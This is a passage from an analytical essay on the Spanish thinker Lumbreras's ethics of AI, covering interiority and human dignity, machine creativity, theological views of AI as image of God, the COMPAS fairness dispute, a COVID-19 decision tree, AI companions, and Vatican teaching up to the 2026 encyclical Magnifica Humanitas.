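Jurado González (2023) raises another objection in *Por una aproximación humanista no reaccionaria a la IA*, published in the chair's own journal, *Razón y Fe*. The paper starts from the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer's warning that believers should not use God to fill the gaps in scientific knowledge, because God then has less room every time knowledge grows. Jurado González thinks some Christian humanists now defend human nature in the same way. Whenever a machine masters a task, they decide that the task never required intelligence. Computer scientists call this the "AI effect", and one of them, Larry Tesler, is credited with defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

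Jurado González leaves the writers he criticises unnamed, out of courtesy. He names Lumbreras only to agree with her. He shares her view that dignity lies less in the rational mind than in relationships that connect one interiority with another, and he expects her emergence criterion to be crucial. Many of the writers he criticises also make claims that she does not. Some say, for example, that only humans have emotions or teach one another. He answers that experienced ants lead beginners to food and adjust their speed to the learner's.

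Even so, her argument follows the pattern he warns about. Playing chess used to count as a sign of human uniqueness, but now that machines can play it, enjoying chess counts instead.

Lumbreras can answer that enjoyment differs from the earlier tasks because no machine can take it over by getting a higher score, so she will not have to revise her position again when the next model comes out. She also did not invent interiority in response to computers, since Ricoeur had made it central long before they could play chess well. This is a good answer, but if no achievement counts as evidence of interiority, then no achievement could show her that she was wrong about a machine.

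Jurado González takes from Pascal the idea that human greatness lies in knowing our own wretchedness. He thinks AI may never take this from us, because we would probably never be able to tell if a machine had it. He admits that his approach may be open to his own criticism, and recommends suspending judgement. He thinks it is as rash to say that AI will never reach human intelligence as to say that it surely will. Lumbreras's position in 2022 fits this advice better than her position in 2024.

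He also treats symbol grounding as a practical problem that engineers might solve. He cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old child has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of information through the eyes alone, roughly a hundred times the 10<sup>13</sup> or so bytes of text used to train a large language model. All of the child's data came from the world rather than from descriptions of it. Cameras and robot bodies could narrow that gap. They would connect a machine's words with things, a connection Lumbreras says is missing, but they would not show that the machine experienced those things.

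### Creativity and purpose

If people are co-creators, it matters whether machines can create. Lumbreras recalled that in Genesis Adam names the animals, a task that she says not even the angels could perform. She argued that paintings, symphonies and mathematical proofs by computers were not true creativity, in which something radically new appears, because everything in them came from rules that a human programmer had ultimately fixed. She recognized that this standard would also exclude much human work, since most artists work within existing forms and most engineers and scientists use known methods. So she added a second condition, that true creativity has a purpose.

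Her claim about rules is doubtful for machines that learn. Jurado González points out that AI has already found strategies in the board game Go that people may never have explored. He adds that large neural networks keep showing abilities that nobody designed them to have.

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal, but not which are good. Programmers designed the training, but teachers also train mathematicians, and nobody credits the teachers with their students' theorems. If creativity means producing something radically new, a strategy no player had thought of has a fair claim to be creative.

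That leaves purpose, which Lumbreras illustrated in 2024 with the example of Jason Allen. He won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture from the image generator Midjourney. Allen said he had spent about a hundred hours on it and made more than 900 drafts, and that the tool needed a creative mind behind it. It is fairly clear here that Midjourney produced the images while Allen knew what he was looking for.

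Go is a harder case, because the new idea came from the machine. Lumbreras could say that people invented the game and care about winning it, while the machine only pursued a goal they had given it. But a doctoral student who solves a problem chosen by a supervisor is still creative. To distinguish the student from the machine, Lumbreras would have to say that the problem comes to matter to the student, who can be frustrated by it and delighted at solving it. "Purpose" then means a purpose that someone feels. This is reasonable to value, but it makes creativity one more case of interiority rather than separate evidence that machines lack something.

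### The theologians of 2026

Theologians now actively debate whether AI could be an image of God. Jiménez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis?*, finds three positions among them. Dorobantu regards AI as an instrument that can never bear the image, because even a very advanced system could not have a personal relationship with God. Noreen Herzfeld sees AI as an image of the human being, since its designers model it on human thought, action and relationships. In later work she proposed widening the image of God to include other members of a "cognitive family". Braden Molhoek goes furthest, arguing that an artificial general intelligence could bear the image of God because it would be creative, and because machines in constant contact might form deeper communities than ours. His argument about communities is unconvincing, since computers can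 exchange data without caring about each other.

Lumbreras does not belong to any one of these groups. She agrees that machines are instruments if they only calculate, but her view is close to Molhoek's if they come to have experiences. She makes the image of God depend on whether machines have experiences, which nobody has established.

Jiménez-Rodríguez proposes that AI is a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human being, and so more than an instrument. He argues this by comparing what words mean to AI researchers and to theologians. Researchers use "intelligence" to mean processing information to solve problems, often by optimising a numerical function. In theology, it includes the search for truth and wisdom and is closely connected to the love of God. Theologians extend the human meaning of the word towards perfection when they apply it to God, while engineers narrow it when they apply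 it to machines.

This is a useful warning against arguments that switch from one meaning to the other. But it does not establish what machines have or lack, because engineers define intelligence by what they can measure, and a system may have properties that their definition leaves out. His other main point, that the whole person rather than any single quality bears the image of God, could help Lumbreras more. Interiority could then be one aspect of the image, alongside the body, freedom and relationships, and human dignity would not have to depend on it alone.

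Sols also speculates about a more distant future, in which he expects AI programs to link up into a single "digital being", neither human nor divine, that nobody will fully understand or control. Augustine wrote of living *coram Deo*, before God. Sols thinks people will increasingly live *coram machinae*, before the machine, and will stop seeing themselves as the summit of creation. He denies that AI is really intelligent, because it is not a free and conscious subject, but he says it will produce programs no human designed, and that these will be co-creators too.

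So Sols calls machines co-creators without requiring the inner life that Lumbreras considers necessary. Lumbreras is closer to Hefner here. In his account, co-creating is a calling, and a program that writes other programs has not answered that calling unless it is aware of being called.

Amo Usanos and Farrugia, writing after Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, deny machines the title altogether. They describe AI as at most a "co-producer of intentionality", meaning that it helps determine what people pay attention to and aim at. They draw on a branch of philosophy that studies how tools change experience. A blind man stops noticing his stick as an object and feels the ground at its tip. AI can become part of thinking in a similar way. A search engine ranks results before anyone reads them, and a recommendation system affects which news is easy to find, so people choose from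 options that a machine has already arranged.

They complain that Lumbreras overlooks this and treats relationships as a safe place for the image of God, when technology can enter into relationships and change them. The criticism does not refute her theory of the image, since only someone with an inner life can have their attention steered. But it does show that her question about whether machines have interiority is not the only one that matters for human dignity, because a machine that feels nothing can still change what people notice, whom they talk to and what they decide.

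## Decisions, machine companions and Church teaching, 2021 to 2026

Lumbreras's practical rule for machines that feel nothing but still affect people's lives is that AI may support a decision that carries moral weight but must never make it. She was already close to this rule in January 2021, at an online seminar of the Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid. The philosopher Alfredo Marcos argued there that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name and proposed "delegated control systems". Lumbreras preferred "decision support systems", according to Fundación Pablo VI's *Explotación de datos y verdad científica* (2021). Her term describes how she thinks people should use these machines, while Marcos's describes what people already do, such as leaving most stock-market investment decisions to them.

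### Why a machine may not decide

In her 2024 text for Salta, Lumbreras argues that people are responsible for a decision only if they understand it and make it freely. In her view, machines only manipulate symbols, so they have neither understanding nor freedom and cannot be responsible for anything. She concludes that nobody may ever delegate a decision to an AI, but later in the text she limits this to decisions that need moral judgement or a deep understanding of the context. She needs that limit because her rule would otherwise cover card-fraud detection, which she lists among the automated decisions that have little effect on daily life, and a bank clerk would have to consider each case before blocking a stolen card.

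Even the narrower rule goes further than the argument supports. In the same text, Lumbreras says we do not know whether machines could ever understand. That is a good reason not to rely on a machine's understanding now, but justifying "never" would require showing that no machine could understand.

By 2026 she sounded more certain. In chapter 2 of the textbook by Amo Usanos and colleagues, she and Amo Usanos say the answer to whether autonomous systems can be moral agents is easily no. They draw on *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, to argue that a machine can choose between options but only a human being can decide, because deciding takes beliefs, moral emotions, free will and the ability to reconsider one's reasons. They add that even strong AI would not decide, because deciding involves feeling and will. Yet earlier in the chapter they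 define strong AI as an artificial mind like ours in every respect, including experience. Such a machine would have feelings by definition, so they could argue that nobody will ever build one, but not that it would be unable to decide.

The argument also assumes that whatever makes a decision must be able to answer for it. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and shocks it when the rhythm becomes dangerous. The device understands nothing, yet the patient's life depends on it because there is no time to ask a cardiologist. The doctors and the manufacturer answer for what it does. *Antiqua et nova*, as quoted in chapter 2, allows for this, since it holds people who use AI for a task responsible for the power they have delegated. If people remain responsible even when a machine acts, the machine's inability to take responsibility is not by itself a sufficient argument against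 delegation.

A better reason is that the person affected by a decision may want to question it. Someone who is refused a loan can ask a bank official why, mention something the file left out and perhaps change the official's mind. A machine without understanding may be unable to take account of a point that nobody foresaw. This reason applies to judgements about people but not to judgements about heart rhythms, so it draws the line roughly where Lumbreras wants it.

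Speakers made a similar point about courts at a seminar that her chair organised in December 2023, days after the European Union reached a provisional deal on its AI Act. According to Fundación Pablo VI, they considered whether AI could help review legal cases and argued that a system might contain every law and still lack the judgement to interpret them. But language models handle unforeseen details much better than the scoring programs Lumbreras usually discusses, so this reason for the rule may weaken as these models improve.

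### Approving what a machine proposes

Lumbreras and Amo Usanos classify AI systems by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the machine recommends and a person decides, as with aids to medical diagnosis. With a human "on the loop", the machine decides and a person can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts unsupervised, and they think the ethical problems multiply in this case.

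In practice the first arrangement can turn into the third. Suppose an official has to review 200 loan recommendations in an eight-hour day. That leaves less than two and a half minutes for each, and rejecting a recommendation probably takes longer than accepting it. The machine then decides nearly every case, although the official is formally in the loop.

The chapter's advice to users would rule this out. Lumbreras and Amo Usanos say people should use AI only when they can check the result against their own knowledge and experience. The loan official would need enough time and information to reach an independent view, and the freedom to reject the recommendation without penalty. A bank that bought the system to save staff time has little reason to provide any of these.

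The same test may be too strict for medicine. In an interview with Fundación Pablo VI, Lumbreras said that AI can use knowledge lying "asleep" in medical records to predict who is likely to have a relapse of Crohn's disease, which would be impossible without AI. If so, doctors cannot check such a prediction against their experience, because they have never noticed the pattern behind it. They can still check how often the system has been right about similar patients, much as they rely on published trials when they prescribe a drug.

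### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

Lumbreras wants AI systems to be transparent, so that people can see how they reach their results and correct them. Her main example of the problems with opaque systems is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it in 2016, using the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida.

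According to the summary of the 2021 seminar, ProPublica found that race was one of the main variables in the COMPAS program. This is wrong, because the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race. Lumbreras's 2024 account is more accurate. She says Black reoffenders were overrepresented in the data, and that the program gave Black prisoners worse predictions whatever their history. ProPublica did find that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher risk score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records. But its data came mainly from people awaiting trial, while Lumbreras describes decisions about parole.

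ProPublica's best-known finding was about errors:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were fair because they meant about the same for both groups, as the last row suggests. It put the unequal errors down to the different rates of rearrest. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova later showed how these quantities are connected:

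false alarms = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

Here *p* is the share of a group who are rearrested, *v* is the share of higher-risk ratings that are correct, and *m* is the share of rearrested people whom the program had rated lower risk. The first fraction is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so if *v* and *m* were the same for both groups, the program would still raise more false alarms about Black defendants. Only perfect prediction or equal rearrest rates would remove the conflict.

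ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore using different standards of fairness, and publishing the program's formula would not have shown which was right. Fundación Pablo VI quotes Lumbreras making a related point in a talk on rights at a course on Catholic social teaching, where she said that we cannot ask AI to be just, but we can ask people to act justly. With COMPAS, someone has to decide how many people who would not reoffend can acceptably be detained to stop others who would.

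Transparency would still help defendants, who cannot easily challenge a calculation that a company keeps secret. Some participants in the 2021 seminar objected that only complex models work on real problems, but the evidence on COMPAS supports Lumbreras. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

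Others at the seminar pointed out that nobody fully understands the human brain either, yet people accept human decisions. But a judge usually has to give reasons, which a higher court can examine without understanding the judge's brain.

### The COVID-19 decision tree

Lumbreras's example of a transparent system is a decision tree, a chain of questions that she compares to a choose-your-own-adventure book. She says her team built one during the pandemic to predict which patients would need help with breathing, and cites a 2020 paper by José Luis Izquierdo and colleagues. But the tree in that paper predicts admission to intensive care.

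Izquierdo and colleagues used software to search health records in the Spanish region of Castilla-La Mancha, and found 10,504 people with COVID-19 between January and late March 2020. Of 1,353 patients in hospital, 83 went into intensive care. The most useful small set of predictors of intensive care admission was age, fever and rapid breathing. Patients under 56 who were not breathing rapidly and had a temperature below 39 °C were not admitted. Patients aged 40 to 79 were likely to be admitted if they were breathing rapidly and had delayed going to the emergency department after seeing a primary care doctor.

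Needing help with breathing depends on the patient's condition, but going into intensive care also depends on a doctor's decision and a free bed. Many Spanish hospitals were running out of beds in March 2020. If doctors gave the remaining beds to younger patients, the tree may have learned whom they chose rather than who needed care, and the upper age limit of 79 might reflect this.

Because the tree is readable, a doctor can see that limit and question it, which would be much harder with a black box. But a doctor cannot tell from the tree's questions how its makers defined the outcome, and Lumbreras's own summary describes that outcome inaccurately. The training data also included only 83 intensive-care cases, which raises the risk of overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its data. Lumbreras illustrates overfitting with a program that links reoffending to a reflection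 in the corner of prisoners' photographs.

### Companions without needs

The Salta text also discusses machine companions. Replika and XiaoIce provide "virtual partners" that adapt to a user's tastes and moods, while the robot Pepper and the tabletop assistant ElliQ talk with older people and give them reminders. Lumbreras asks whether a relationship makes sense if only one side has needs and the other exists only to respond to them. The cockatoo in her favourite example, by contrast, needs feeding. She worries that people who get used to such company will become lonelier and worse at relating to others.

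If the machine feels nothing, she is right that something important is missing, because its user can never comfort it or make a real sacrifice for it. But a widower may know this and still enjoy talking to it in the evenings. Researchers would need to study whether the habit harms him.

The findings so far are mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion program relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. The study randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but not to different amounts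 of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. ChatGPT is also a general assistant rather than a virtual partner. People could feel relief after each conversation and still become more isolated over several years. That is closer to what Lumbreras fears, and neither study could measure it.

In chapter 2 of the textbook, she and Amo Usanos add the risk of deception, since a lonely person may come to believe that the machine really keeps them company. *Antiqua et nova* forbids presenting AI as a person. Lumbreras and Berta Ruiz wrote chapter 22, on spirituality and accompaniment. The question is especially difficult in spiritual guidance, because someone may turn to a machine for it just when they most need to be understood.

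### The 2026 textbook

Lumbreras had already spoken on the ethics of AI at an April 2024 philosophy conference that her chair helped to organise, according to Comillas Pontifical University's *The challenges and opportunities of AI from a philosophical perspective* (2024). The 23 chapters of *Ética de la inteligencia artificial* range from data protection and medicine to war and democracy, and she co-wrote four of them. Chapter 1, with Álvaro López, explains how AI works and rejects three myths: that it always works well, that it is an impenetrable black box, and that anything that talks like a human thinks like one. Chapter 5, with Francesc Torralba, deals with transparency, bias, security and people's vulnerability to algorithms.

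In the general ethical scheme of Chapter 2, Lumbreras and Amo Usanos start from values such as dignity and freedom, and protect them with the four classic principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Technical requirements put the principles into practice, and the people using the technology also need virtues. The philosophers Adela Cortina and Luciano Floridi would add explainability as a fifth principle, but Lumbreras and Amo Usanos count it as a requirement. If explanations are only a means to safe and fair results, a system that achieves those results without explaining itself might be acceptable, whereas if explainability is a principle, a defendant deserves an explanation even when the system's score is right.

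The two authors also return to Lumbreras's "filtered decision making", the separate module that blocks forbidden actions. They call it very similar to the constitution that Anthropic gave its chatbot Claude in 2023, and say Claude's answers are checked against rules and reworked before the user sees them. But Anthropic's published method applies the constitution during training. The model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then learns from the revisions. Lumbreras's filter works from outside and cannot learn, so it is a very different safeguard.

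Lumbreras and Amo Usanos deny that machines can be moral agents, but they leave open whether people might owe machines anything. They describe Floridi's view that everything made of information deserves some moral consideration, and a February 2025 open letter in which more than a hundred signatories warned that conscious AI might suffer. The letter called for research to prevent this and for limits on developing such systems.

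In the chapter's closing section on human nature, Lumbreras and Amo Usanos are more dismissive of machine experience. They use integrated information theory and the "4E" approach, which treats the mind as dependent on a body acting in its surroundings, to argue that today's systems only compute. But the two accounts differ on what these systems lack. Under integrated information theory, a machine without a body could in principle be conscious if its physical parts were connected in the right way, while the 4E approach makes that much harder to accept.

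### *Antiqua et nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Chapter 2 also uses *Antiqua et nova* to support Lumbreras's view that technology is not neutral. The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education, which issued the note jointly, say in paragraph 36 that scientific and technical work is never neutral because it is a human undertaking. Lumbreras and Amo Usanos add that anyone who ignores the purposes of a system's makers can judge the system only by whether it works.

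They connect this with paragraph 54, which warns that AI could serve the technocratic paradigm, Pope Francis's name for treating every problem as one that technology alone can solve. A court thinks this way if it asks only how accurately COMPAS predicts rearrest and not which errors are acceptable. On this argument, designers are answerable for their aims, but those aims do not determine how others will use what they build. A hospital could use the COVID-19 tree to prepare intensive-care beds early or to turn patients away.

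In the note, the Vatican offices largely agree with Lumbreras on dignity, since both refuse to measure people's worth by what they can do. The offices also say that people must make decisions about medical treatment and never hand them to AI. This is her rule against delegation applied to medicine.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), addresses "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers, and the Vatican released it ten days later (Sala Stampa, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Lumbreras does not seem to have commented on it publicly, so any comparison has to rely on her other work.

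Her fellow textbook director, Navarro Mendizabal (2026), did respond to the encyclical within a week of its release. In *La IA no es neutral*, he welcomed it for treating AI as more than a neutral tool. He singled out the Pope's call to "disarm" AI, which he took to mean bringing it under public control and directing it to the common good. He also argued for stronger regulation and legal responsibility. A working group from Spain's Jesuit universities stressed the Pope's concern that concentrated technological power is harder to govern, according to jesuits.eu. The encyclical describes technology as taking on the character of those who conceive, finance, regulate and use it.

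Lumbreras has written mostly about the last of these groups. Her advice on checking results and protecting personal data is for users, but even careful users cannot inspect a model that a company keeps secret. In the interview she also criticised Facebook for promoting posts that make people angry, and called for legislation against online threats to children. But the textbook's section on concentrated power is by Julio Martínez, a Jesuit, and her own demand for transparency depends on someone having the power to enforce it.

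Lumbreras told Fundación Pablo VI that automation would end some stable professions, perhaps including accountancy. She also described consulting firms that could not find people with basic analytical skills, because machines had taken over the tasks on which beginners used to learn. She suggested that society might rethink which work it pays for and recognise the value of care, which fits her view that looking after someone is more than completing a task. But she did not say where the money would come from. If most of the gains from automation go to a few companies, governments may have to tax those companies to pay people who look after relatives.
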